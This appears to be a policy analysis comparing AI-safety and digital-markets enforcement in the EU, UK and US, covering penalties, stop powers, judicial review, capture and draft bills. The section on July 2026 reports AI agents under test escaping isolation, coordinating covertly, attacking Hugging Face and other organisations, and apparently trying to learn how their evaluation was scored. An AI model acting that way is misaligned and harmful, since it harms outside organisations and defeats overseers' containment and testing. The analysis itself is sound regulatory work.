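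Apple (2026) then announced a single set of terms for the EU, which took effect on 1 October. The new terms replaced the installation charge with a 5 per cent commission on digital sales in apps distributed outside its store. For sales inside the store, Apple now takes 26 per cent from developers on standard terms who use its payment system, and 15 per cent if they send customers to a website to pay. Apple says the changes resolve its disagreements with the Commission over these terms. The Commission welcomed the changes but will monitor how Apple applies them.

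Apple therefore took 17 months after the fine, and almost 31 after the duty began, to reach terms that the Commission welcomed. Those terms may still not produce much competition. Baksheev, who runs an alternative app store, estimates in *Apple's new iOS terms in the EU are live* that such stores handle well under 1 per cent of iPhone app distribution, but he considers Apple's new commission a meaningful improvement.

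In December 2025, nearly eight months after its fine, Meta announced that it would let EU users share less personal data and see less personalised advertising without paying. Apple and Meta have both appealed.

Google started changing its search results and its terms for app developers before the European Commission fined it. According to the Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026), the changes were substantial progress in some areas of search. Google then had 60 days to comply fully. Engadget's *Google will 'degrade' Search in Europe to avoid EU fines* reports that Google planned to show specialised search services such as Expedia more prominently and to remove live prices from its own hotel and airline displays. Google complained that this would make its service worse and that fewer people would book directly with European businesses.

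The Act has changed what these companies do, but through repeated rounds of negotiation, during which the conduct continued in some form. A developer that spent 13 months negotiating over unsafe tests could cause a disaster in the meantime.

The Commission acted faster when it told Google what to do without first proving a breach, taking about six months to issue binding instructions compared with 28 months to issue a fine. The two specification proceedings it opened in January 2026 both ended in July, according to Macfarlanes' *The Price Of Being A Gatekeeper* (2026). The decisions specify which Android functions Google must open up and which data it must share, including with AI services that search the web. Google has appealed and asked the court for interim relief.

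### Enforcement of the AI Act since August 2026

The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose AI models took effect on 2 August 2026, and its AI Office sent formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August.

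The office questioned more than 30 companies about copyright and their failure to publish detailed summaries of their training data. It sent another set of questions about safety, security, independent testing and how developers monitor their models after release. The commissioner for technology, Henna Virkkunen, later confirmed that the office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their AI agents attacked outside organisations, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

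Mondaq explains that such requests come before formal proceedings, although Punto Informatico calls this an investigation. No breach finding, model restriction or fine under these powers had become public by early December 2026. Four months is too short to conclude that the office is weak, since the fastest decisions under the Digital Markets Act took more than a year.

If the answers are insufficient, the Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can fine a provider that refuses access or gives incorrect information, up to the same maximum as for breaking a safety duty. Refusing access is much easier to prove than inadequate testing. The AI Office has opened separate channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for companies that build products on other developers' models.

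It is unclear whether these powers cover a test like the one in the invented case. A Commission official quoted by Punto Informatico said that the office will not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. The official gave the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as an example. On this reading, the office can investigate an escape but not the careless test that made it possible. However, Stan (2026) writes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release, which is hard to reconcile with the official's answer. A court may have to settle the question.

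### Maximum penalties

The maximum penalties differ enormously. The last column applies each of them to a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion.

| Law | Maximum penalty | For a developer with $20 billion in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $1 million |
| Illinois, SB 315 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | $1 million, then $3 million |
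| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $600 million |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 bans | 7% of worldwide turnover or €35 million, whichever is higher | $1.4 billion |
| EU Digital Markets Act | 10% of worldwide turnover, or 20% for some repeated breaches | $2 billion, or $4 billion |
| UK digital markets regime | 10% of worldwide turnover | $2 billion |

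Both digital markets regimes also allow daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion, or about $55 million a day, could owe up to $2.7 million for each day it failed to obey an order.

The same company earns California's maximum penalty in about 26 minutes. Suppose it could make an extra $50 million by skipping its safety checks and releasing a model early. A penalty makes this unprofitable only if its size multiplied by the chance of having to pay it is more than $50 million. With a single $1 million penalty, the company would still profit even if it was certain to pay. With a $600 million penalty, a one in 12 chance of having to pay would cancel the gain.

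The size of the penalty depends heavily on how courts count violations. If a California court treated each of 100 unsafe tests as a separate violation, the penalties could reach $100 million. But if the developer had broken one promise in its safety framework, the court might count a single violation.

Regulators also rarely impose the maximum, so a high maximum in a statute is weak evidence that developers will face high fines. Alphabet, Google's parent company, has annual revenue of about $400 billion, so its fine over search was roughly 0.13 per cent of revenue. For a developer with revenue of $20 billion, the same percentage would be $26 million, which would not cancel a gain of $50 million either. The Commission might be much harsher after a safety failure, and a developer also has to consider its reputation and customers.

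### Ordering a halt

A fine does not stop a test that is still running. That requires stop power, meaning legal authority to halt a model's training, internal use or release. The American state laws rely on monetary sanctions instead. The National Law Review lists only payments as sanctions for Illinois, and SB 53 provides for civil penalties but gives no official the power to halt a model.

Regulators can sometimes act before they have fully proved a breach. In June 2026 the European Commission ordered Meta to restore rival AI assistants' access to WhatsApp, after finding that Meta appeared at first sight to have abused a dominant position. The Commission had not yet reached a full decision, and it used general competition law rather than the Digital Markets Act. Mayer Brown's *What's Happening In Digital Markets Competition Regulation?* (2026) notes that the Italian authority had imposed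 its own interim measures six months earlier.

| | Regulator's order | Court order | EU restriction on market access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Officials | A judge, when an official or an injured party applies | The European Commission |
| Evidence | Whatever the statute requires, such as an apparent breach and an urgent risk | Usually that the applicant will probably win and that irreparable harm is likely | The Commission must consider the measure necessary and appropriate |
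| What it can stop | Training, internal use or release, if the statute allows | The same, if the law gives grounds | Supply of the model in the EU |
| Likely speed | Hours, if officials already know the developer | Hours in an emergency, otherwise weeks or longer | Unknown, because the Commission has not publicly used it |
| Review | A court, afterwards | A higher court | The EU courts, afterwards |

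Requiring a court order best protects the developer against a mistaken halt, because the judge who decides had no part in the investigation. But the judge has to learn the technical facts quickly and may understand less about containing a model than a specialist regulator would.

In the EU, the Commission can request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and a provider that refuses can face the 3 per cent fine. This power suits a released model that the developer runs on its own servers, but it does little about weights the developer has already published. It also fits the invented case badly, because a model under test isn't on the market to be withdrawn.

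The evidence required to halt a test should depend on how much the halt would cost. Suppose stopping the hypothetical test for a week would cost the developer $2 million, and an escape could cause $10 billion in damage. The halt is worthwhile on average if the chance of such an escape during that week is more than one in 5,000. A judge who required irreparable harm to be likely would refuse to stop the test even if the chance was one in 100.

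Stopping the developer's whole business for a week would cost about $385 million in revenue. The chance of disaster would have to be nearly 4 per cent to justify the halt, before counting the losses to customers who depend on its products. A regulator should therefore be able to stop one test on much weaker evidence than it needs to shut down a company.

The statute could let officials halt a test when they have reasonable grounds to suspect that a required safeguard is missing. The lack of a break-out record would be enough. The halt could expire after a few days unless a court extended it. The statute should not make officials estimate the risk, because nobody could reliably tell a chance of one in 5,000 from one in 50,000.

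Even this may be too slow, because a model that has reached an outside system can do a lot of damage in the hours officials need to issue an order. The developer can act faster, which is why the invented requirement on isolating models required it to stop the test within 15 minutes of detecting an unapproved contact. An official stop power is most useful when the developer doesn't notice the danger or refuses to stop.

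### Which approach deters better

Either approach can include large fines and a power to halt work, so their deterrent effect differs mainly in how likely a regulator is to discover a breach. Waiting for visible harm is a poor way to discover breaches by frontier developers, because a developer may skip a check many times without anything going wrong, and when something does go wrong, it may be too late for a fine to matter.

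Suppose a developer runs 100 hacking tests a year and skips the break-out check in ten of them. Suppose also that one in 1,000 tests run without the check leads to an escape that outsiders notice. If the regulator waits for an escape, it has about a 1 per cent chance each year of discovering the problem. If inspectors instead examine 20 of the year's tests at random, and can tell whether staff did the check, they have about a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one breach.

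To cancel a gain of $50 million, a regulator that waits for an escape would have to impose a fine of $5 billion, more than the Digital Markets Act allows for a company of this size even after repeated breaches. A regulator that inspects would need a fine of about $56 million, and it could inspect every frontier developer thoroughly because there are so few of them.

Adjustable requirements probably deter breaches inside a developer better than fixed bans do, provided that they include duties to keep records and admit inspectors. A regulator that knows how a developer runs its tests can specify which records the developer must keep and can tell where to look for gaps. A legislature could also back a fixed ban with general inspection powers, but it would struggle to write record-keeping duties that suit every developer's systems.

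A fixed ban makes breaches easier to find than designation does when outsiders can see the conduct, because customers, researchers and competitors can all report a breach, even by a company that no regulator has designated. The EU also allows higher fines for breaking the Article 5 bans than for breaking the duties on general-purpose models, although a legislature could choose the opposite.

Experience in competition law only partly supports this conclusion. The Commission could give Google detailed instructions much faster than it could punish the company, which favours adjustable requirements. But the CMA imposed its first requirements on Google only in June 2026, so Britain has no record yet of punishing a firm for breaking such requirements.

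Adjustable requirements may also weaken enforcement in a way that the arithmetic leaves out. A regulator that works with the same few companies for years may become reluctant to punish them, particularly if it depends on their cooperation for information or helped to design the practice that failed. Tzanaki and Nowag consider it a strength of the Digital Markets Act that the regulator tries cooperation first and punishes only as a last resort, because dialogue can produce quick solutions. But an AI developer could use the same dialogue to delay enforcement while it continued its tests. A statute could reduce this risk by having officials who don't negotiate the requirements decide on fines, and by setting a minimum fine for starting a dangerous test without a required safeguard.

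## Predictability and the limits on a regulator's discretion

A minimum fine limits a regulator's discretion so that the regulator is stricter. Developers, by contrast, usually want limits because they fear that officials will surprise them or treat them unfairly. They tend to call this a demand for predictability. They want to know whether the law covers them, what it requires, and how the regulator will act, including when it will investigate and whether it will change its position.

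A developer that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations knows that California's SB 53 covers it. It also largely knows its duties, because many of them are commitments it wrote itself, but it can only guess which breaches of those commitments the attorney general will pursue. Google can now read exactly what the CMA requires of its search rankings, but those requirements came about 17 months after the investigation began.

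Supporters of fixed lists argue mainly that companies will know what the law requires. The EU's Digital Markets Act has only partly provided that certainty.

### How gatekeepers learn what the Act requires

For *The Anatomy of the DMA Process*, Feasey, Monti and de Streel interviewed 21 organisations between September 2024 and February 2025, including three gatekeepers and 14 businesses that depend on gatekeepers. The sample is small, and the research centre behind the work takes money from gatekeepers, smaller technology companies and regulators. The interviews describe extensive informal talks between gatekeepers and the European Commission, which the Act barely provides for.

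Gatekeepers complained that officials were often reluctant to tell them whether a planned change would comply. Feasey and colleagues suggest several reasons. The Commission considered some duties clear enough already. Officials accustomed to competition cases tend to reject offers until a company makes an acceptable one, without saying in advance what they would accept. Staff may also have had no agreed way to weigh competing aims, or may have feared that, once they had learned more, a company would use their early guidance against them in court.

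That last fear would be stronger in AI safety. An official might approve a developer's test environment in March, then discover a weakness in May that the developer never mentioned. But a regulator can take the risk of giving guidance, as Japan's competition authority did when it published guidelines on a similar law for smartphone software before companies had to comply.

Some of the uncertainty that gatekeepers complain about evidently suits them. They could have asked the Commission for a formal decision specifying what they had to do, but none had. Feasey and colleagues think gatekeepers may expect better terms in private, and may worry that the Commission would feel obliged to enforce a published decision.

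The businesses that depend on gatekeepers mostly thought the duties were fairly clear, or at least that some gatekeepers were plainly breaking them. They found the Commission harder to predict. Some described it as a "black box" because they never learned what officials did with the information businesses gave them. Gatekeepers also couldn't tell when informal talks would turn into formal proceedings.

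In *The Digital Markets Act*, a study for the technology trade association CCIA Europe, Cisnal de Ugarte, Fleischer and Hickey (2025) conclude that companies can follow few, if any, of the Act's duties without further interpretation. The association has an interest in that conclusion, but the interviews support a milder version of it. The study suggests presuming that a practice is lawful if the Commission has not acted against it within a certain period. This might work where competitors are quick to complain, but it would be dangerous in safety regulation, where officials may not object to a careless test because they have never heard of it.

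A better suggestion, from Feasey and colleagues, is that gatekeepers seeking early guidance should supply evidence from trials. A safety authority could likewise give a developer a written opinion on its test environment in return for the results of repeated attempts to break out of it. The opinion should lapse if the developer withheld something important or began testing a more capable model.

### Restraints on the authority

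A hypothetical safety authority, modelled on the CMA, wants to punish a developer for criticising it. Every other developer has 15 minutes to stop a hacking test after a model contacts an unapproved system, but the authority wants to give this developer one minute.

A regulator that wanted to punish a firm for criticism by shortening its deadline would need a purpose that its statute allows. Punishing a critic would not qualify, but preventing severe harm would, and a shorter deadline might plausibly do that. A restriction on purposes is therefore weak protection against officials who hide their motives.

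The authority would also have to consult and give reasons. The developer could use the consultation to point out that nobody else faces a one-minute limit, and a court could later compare the reasons with the evidence. Giving reasons is more difficult in safety regulation, because they may describe a weakness that attackers could exploit. The authority could publish a summary and give the full reasons to the developer and the court.

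The authority would probably have the most trouble showing proportionality. It would have to show that 15 minutes was too long for this developer in particular, for example because its models were better at breaking into networks. But when nobody knows much about a danger, officials can justify a wide range of precautions as proportionate.

Deadlines protect a company from an endless investigation, which can itself be a punishment. The CMA's investigations have fixed time limits, but it has no comparable deadline for deciding on a new requirement, so a hostile authority could keep a company under threat of one for years.

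### What a court can change

If the authority went ahead anyway, the developer could go to court. Its chances would depend on what the court could decide.

In a review of legality, judges ask whether the authority had the power to act, followed the right procedure and reached a decision that was rational and, where the statute requires it, proportionate. If the decision fails any of these tests, they normally cancel it and send the matter back to the authority. In a full rehearing, or appeal on the merits, they can replace the authority's judgement with their own. If a developer argued that 30 minutes was as safe as 15, a court reviewing legality would check whether the authority had considered the argument and had evidence for its answer. A court rehearing the case could choose 30 minutes itself.

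In the UK regime, the Competition Appeal Tribunal reviews designations, conduct requirements and findings of breach for legality only. A company can appeal against a fine on the merits, and the tribunal can reduce or cancel it. The EU's courts similarly review most Commission decisions for legality, but can cancel, reduce or increase fines under both the Digital Markets Act and the AI Act.

This division would suit AI safety fairly well. A fine punishes past conduct, and judges are used to deciding how much punishment is fair. They know much less than a specialist authority about containing a model, and if they reheard every requirement in full, wealthy developers would have a good way to cause delay. But under this division, a poor requirement can remain in force if the authority followed the procedure and gave a defensible reason.

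### MetLife and the Financial Stability Oversight Council

Even a review of legality can undo a designation. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress allowed the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), a group of senior American financial regulators, to place important companies other than banks under Federal Reserve supervision. The council could designate a company whose "material financial distress" could threaten the country's financial stability. The law firm Paul, Weiss counts four designations, of AIG, GE Capital, Prudential Financial and the insurer MetLife. MetLife was the only one of the four to sue.

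The law favoured the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) because a court could rescind a designation only if it was "arbitrary and capricious". The law firm Hughes Hubbard describes this in *Risk Is in the Eye of the Beholder* as a narrow test that requires only a rational basis. The *MetLife v FSOC Amicus Brief of 15 Law Profs* (2015) argued that MetLife's designation easily passed.

Judge Rosemary Collyer disagreed and rescinded the designation in March 2016. She accepted that MetLife was the kind of company the council could designate, according to Simpson Thacher's *MetLife Wins Court Ruling Removing FSOC’s “Too-Big-to-Fail” Designation* (2016), but called the process "fatally flawed". Collyer (2016) wrote in *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council* that the council had defined the statute's main terms in published guidance and then disregarded two of those definitions.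 Insurance Journal's *Judge Calls FSOC Review of MetLife ‘Fatally Flawed;’ Government Vows Appeal* (2016) reports that the council had not analysed how vulnerable MetLife was to financial distress. Hughes Hubbard adds that the council had deliberately ignored what designation would cost MetLife.

The government appealed, but dropped the appeal in January 2018 after a change of administration. By October that year the council had released the other three companies, and it has not designated another since. Its 2019 guidance made designation a last resort, only after trying to regulate risky activities across the industry. The Biden administration replaced that guidance in 2023. In March 2026 FSOC's *Authority to Require Supervision and Regulation of Certain Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026) proposed another replacement, which would largely restore the 2019 approach, according to Debevoise's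 *Back to the Future* (2026). Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) note that the council would again have to weigh costs and benefits, in line with the MetLife ruling, and assess how likely a company is to fall into financial distress.

The council has repeatedly changed how it applies the statutory test, although the test itself has stayed the same, so even a company that knew the law well could not have predicted its decisions. An automatic threshold would have been applied more consistently.

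The ruling also points to a risk for anyone drafting an AI law. Financial regulators can study an insurer's accounts and the history of failed insurers, but nobody has comparable records of AI models causing disasters. If a court required an estimate of how likely a developer was to cause one, a safety authority might never be able to designate any developer. The statute should state that a developer's capabilities or spending are enough to designate it.

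### Steering a regulator towards growth

A government can also change how a regulator behaves by choosing who runs it. In January 2025 British ministers replaced the CMA's chair, Marcus Bokkerink, with an interim chair, Doug Gurr, who had previously run Amazon's British business. In May they issued a "strategic steer", a public statement of priorities that asked the CMA to support economic growth.

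The government said that regulators had to do more to encourage investment and that the CMA needed a chair who shared this aim. The steer does not bind the CMA, which still decides its own cases. Critics saw a concession to large technology companies.

The steer did not stop the CMA from designating Google and Apple that October or from imposing three requirements on Google in 2026. The CMA did accept promises about app stores instead of imposing binding requirements, which is consistent with the steer, but the CMA might have done this without it.

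Elected ministers are entitled to decide how much weight growth should have, and it is better for them to do so in published guidance than in private phone calls. But a safety authority would face the same pressure whenever a costly requirement threatened a large investment. Its statute could let ministers set general priorities in public but forbid them to intervene in individual cases or dismiss the authority's chair over a decision.

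### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The American government's dispute with Anthropic is about military purchasing, but it shows what officials can do with the power to label a company. The Department of Defense was using Anthropic's Claude models under terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The department demanded terms that allowed "all lawful uses".

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He threatened that if it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk or compel it to supply Claude under a law meant for companies essential to national security. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the supply chain risk label. He signed a formal determination on 3 March.

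The department relied on two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

| | Section 3252 of the armed forces code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Court and date | District court in California, 27 August 2026 | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September 2026, by two votes to one |
| Risk the government must identify | An "adversary" may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system | "Any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
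| Must the company have a bad motive? | Yes | No |
| Why the government acted, according to the court | To punish criticism | To end a contractual dispute |
| Could it hear Anthropic afterwards? | No | Yes, because it needed to act quickly |
| Result | Label unlawful | Label upheld |

In its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government's whole justification was a four-page memorandum, written after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. The department had earlier given Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. By the time of the ruling, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model, but it still argued that it could not trust Anthropic, partly because of the company's increasingly hostile statements to the press.

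The government did better in Washington with its argument that the dispute was about a contract, and that the military could not depend on a supplier that might stop its product from doing authorised work. The majority found "ample support" for the decision. It had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but held that the statute depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The judges also noted that the department had never retaliated during the company's years of safety advocacy, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

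Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that the government could now label any contractor that enforced restrictions it disliked, even lawful ones applied in good faith. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

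The Washington ruling creates a particular problem for safety law because it treated restrictions that Anthropic had trained into Claude as manipulation, and a safety regulator might one day require developers to train in such restrictions. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that seventeen former officials told the court that developers may avoid safeguards if any that the Pentagon dislikes can lead to a label. The officials also objected that Hegseth had announced the decision before supplying the reasons.

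The opposite results owe much to a few words in each statute. A safety law should define the risk narrowly enough that a disagreement with the government cannot qualify. Designation should bring only safety duties, since officials would have less to gain from designating a company if doing so did not cut it off from its customers. The authority should be separate from any department that buys AI.

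### Secret criteria for releases

Some people suspect that the federal government already holds back new models using unstated criteria. They have some reason for suspicion, because the test for covered frontier models is classified and the White House has not published its framework.

The claim that officials block releases is much harder to support. The government describes the scheme as voluntary, and Anthropic restricted its Mythos model before the June executive order, so a delayed or limited release does not show that officials demanded it.

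However, informal pressure would leave little public evidence. A developer that hopes to sell to the government may find it hard to refuse a request to wait, especially after seeing what happened to Anthropic. The government could dispel much of the suspicion, without revealing the test, by publishing how many models it had examined, how long each examination took and whether it had asked any developer to delay.

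### Capture by the regulated companies

Regulators can also become too friendly to the companies they supervise, which economists call capture. George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A company with billions at stake will follow every consultation closely, while most members of the public, who each have little at stake, will not.

Several features of frontier AI make capture likely. A handful of developers employ most of the people who understand the newest models and control access to those models. Officials may hope to work for these developers later, and may come to see problems as the developers do. Capture can also produce strict rules, if established developers persuade a regulator to adopt procedures that only a large company can afford.

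Supporters of fixed lists argue that a regulator with less discretion is less worth capturing. But companies also lobby legislatures, as opponents of SB 53 did. In late 2023 the French, German and Italian governments, whose countries had promising AI companies, tried to replace the AI Act's binding duties for the most general models with self-regulation. They failed, but they came close enough to delay the negotiations.

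Lobbying over a statute is usually more visible than lobbying a regulator, because legislators vote in public and journalists pay attention. A captured regulator does its damage through many small decisions that outsiders barely notice. But the results of lobbying over a statute last longer. If a developer talks a regulator into a weak requirement, the next head of the authority can correct it after a consultation, whereas a loophole in a statute may survive for years because nobody can assemble a majority to close it.

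The small number of developers may help a little, because an authority can compare them. One gatekeeper told Feasey and colleagues that the Commission had compared its compliance with other gatekeepers'. If one AI developer claims that a 15-minute shutdown is impossible and another manages it in five, officials do not need to take the first company's word. Comparison fails when all the developers share an interest in weak rules. An authority would also need to pay outside experts to argue against the developers, publish its meetings with them, and stop its officials from taking jobs with them too soon after leaving.

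### Delegating power to an American agency

In the United States, the courts also limit how much Congress can leave to a federal agency. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (June 2024), the Supreme Court overturned *Chevron*, a 1984 precedent that required courts to accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute. Judges must now decide for themselves what the statute means, although they may find the agency's view persuasive.

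If Congress told an agency to make developers "contain" dangerous models, the agency might read this to include protecting the weights from theft. Before 2024, a court that found the word ambiguous would have accepted that reading if it was reasonable. Now the court would adopt the reading it considers best, which might not be the agency's.

*Loper Bright* still allows Congress to expressly authorise an agency to define a term, fill in details or do what is "appropriate" within set limits. Judges then check that the agency stayed within those limits and reasoned properly. They still defer to an agency's findings of fact, so they would review a decision to allow 15 minutes for a shutdown less strictly than a decision about what "contain" means.

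Other doctrines matter more for drastic powers. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the US Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authority from Congress to settle a question of great economic and political importance. An order to halt the training of a leading model would probably raise such a question, so Congress would have to grant that power explicitly. Congress must also give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, but this requirement is easy to satisfy. The court last struck down a statute on that ground in 1935, and in 2025 it rejected a similar challenge to the fund that subsidises telephone and internet services.

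A federal regulator's power to impose penalties is also limited. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that the federal securities regulator could not impose civil penalties for fraud in its own hearings, because the defendant was entitled to a jury. A federal safety agency would therefore probably have to go to court to fine a developer for lying about its risks.

American law therefore allows adjustable requirements if Congress writes the grant of power carefully. Parliament's list of the subjects that the CMA's requirements may cover would be a reasonable model. But an agency facing a danger outside the listed subjects would have to ask Congress for more power, and could no longer rely on judges to accept a broad reading of its existing power.

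## Current proposals, tested on the containment failures of July 2026

Neither Congress nor the British Parliament has yet given any authority power to write requirements for frontier developers. Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, describes several bipartisan American bills, none of them yet law, that would require audits, incident reports and testing before release, or let somebody suspend a dangerous system. The main options appear in four proposals from a British parliamentary committee, an American campaign group, Anthropic, and senators of both parties. All four became public after OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026, so it is fair to ask what each would have done about it.

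### What happened in July 2026

Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out long tasks by themselves) attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that the attackers were probably its own agents and moved to contain them, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). OpenAI had been running the agents to evaluate their hacking ability.

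METR's August report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation scored them, rather than to steal the answers.

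Other developers then checked their own records. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during tests dating back to April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reported that malicious software from one of the models ran on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It's Not Enough* also names Meta among the companies whose models broke through safeguards.

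The companies took corrective steps without any order from a regulator:

- OpenAI paused training aimed at new releases for two weeks, and kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).
- Anthropic stopped outside evaluations of hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).
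- Anthropic later moved the start of its next model's main training from November to January 2027. It also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, as Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports.

These decisions were expensive but did not end the problem. On 20 September, just over three weeks after OpenAI restarted its largest run, an agent in training contacted an outside service that OpenAI had meant to block. OpenAI stopped that run and announced a much wider pause for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

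### The Commons committee's proposed bill

The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026) on 18 November. The report finds ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. Laws elsewhere already fill some of them, at least partly.

| Gap in Britain | Closest existing law elsewhere |
|---|---|
| 1. No definition of acceptable harm or risk thresholds | California defines catastrophic risk, but developers set the thresholds |
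| 2. No legal power to get access to models | The European Commission can evaluate models |
| 3. No independent check on safety claims | Illinois requires yearly audits from 2028 |
| 4. Weak controls on training, containment and internal use | American states require developers to assess internal use |
| 5. No duty to produce safety evidence before release | The EU's voluntary code calls for a report by release |
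| 6. No mandatory incident reporting | New York and Illinois set a 72-hour deadline |
| 7. No power to stop dangerous work | The EU can restrict a model's supply |
| 8. Weak safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse | The EU applies its full duties to open models with systemic risk |
| 9. Inadequate liability and redress | Ordinary liability law |
| 10. Weak protection for whistleblowers | California and Illinois forbid retaliation |

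The fourth and seventh gaps matter most for the July failures, and the existing laws are weak on both. No law in the right-hand column lets an official stop a developer's internal test.

The committee wants the government to bring in an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* sets out the design. Ministers, who answer to Parliament, would decide how much risk the public should accept. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, would supply the technical evidence. A new regulator would enforce the requirements and could pause high-risk training and testing, delay or forbid a release, and suspend a service.

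Keeping AISI separate from the regulator is sensible, because developers give AISI access to their models voluntarily and might give it less if it could also punish them. A regulator with its own right to inspect would depend less on their goodwill. Letting ministers decide how much risk is acceptable answers an objection to the American state laws, which let the company that profits from a release decide how much danger other people should bear. But ministers are also the most exposed to pressure when a costly safeguard threatens an investment.

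Developers of "designated high-risk systems" would have to substantiate their safety claims and give independent evaluators meaningful access. Any material change in a system's abilities, safeguards or use would trigger a new assessment. This suits a field where a model can change greatly between yearly reviews, but developers adjust their systems constantly, so somebody still has to decide which changes are material.

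Jurisdiction is a bigger problem. The committee acknowledges that American and Chinese companies, which are outside Britain's legal reach, develop most of the leading models. A British regulator could keep a model off the British market, but it would have little power to inspect a data centre in Texas.

### The blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation

In August, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) published *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, its plan for a federal law. The plan would keep the safety frameworks that developers already write, but a federal regulator would set minimum standards for them.

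A developer would come into scope automatically if it had trained, or begun to train, a model using at least 10^26 operations and had spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. The regulator would review the compute threshold on a fixed cycle and eventually replace it with a test of capabilities. These rules would fully cover the hypothetical laboratory with small revenue and the best hacking model, which the American state laws do not fully cover. They would still not cover the fine-tuner that specialised another developer's model.

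Each framework would have to cover five kinds of risk:

- chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons;
- hacking;
- the automation of AI research;
- harmful manipulation;
- autonomy, including loss of control.

The regulator could add to this list but not remove anything from it. It could raise its standards at each review but never reduce the public's margin of safety.

Government examiners would check whether the developer follows its framework and whether the framework is good enough. The Illinois auditors will examine only compliance. ARI would never let a private auditor decide whether a framework is good enough, but private evaluators could take over part of the compliance checks if enough competent ones appeared. Developers would pay them through a fund that the regulator controls, and a cap would limit how much of an evaluator's revenue could come from any single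 developer. In the final phase, the government would choose one of the two evaluators for each risk. These rules should make it harder for a developer to shop for a lenient evaluator.

In an emergency, named senior officials could order a developer to halt training, internal use or release. The order would take effect at once and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. If the government did ask, the order would stay in force for a limited time while the court considered the request. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm to grant the extension. The whole law would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

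The examiners would need a lot of money. ARI asks for dedicated funding and special powers to hire, but has not estimated the cost. Each developer would need ten examinations, two kinds for each of five risks, which makes 50 to 100 for the five to ten frontier developers in the United States. The federal centre that would supply much of the technical analysis has about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of what AISI gets, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. If the centre spent its whole budget on examinations, it would have $100,000 to $200,000 for each.

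### Anthropic's draft bill

In October, Reuters relayed a Politico report that Anthropic had privately pitched a draft bill to members of Congress. The bill is based on a policy framework Anthropic published in June. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the framework covers developers of very large models with annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion. The spending test closes the gap that lets a well-funded company with few customers avoid California's heavier duties.

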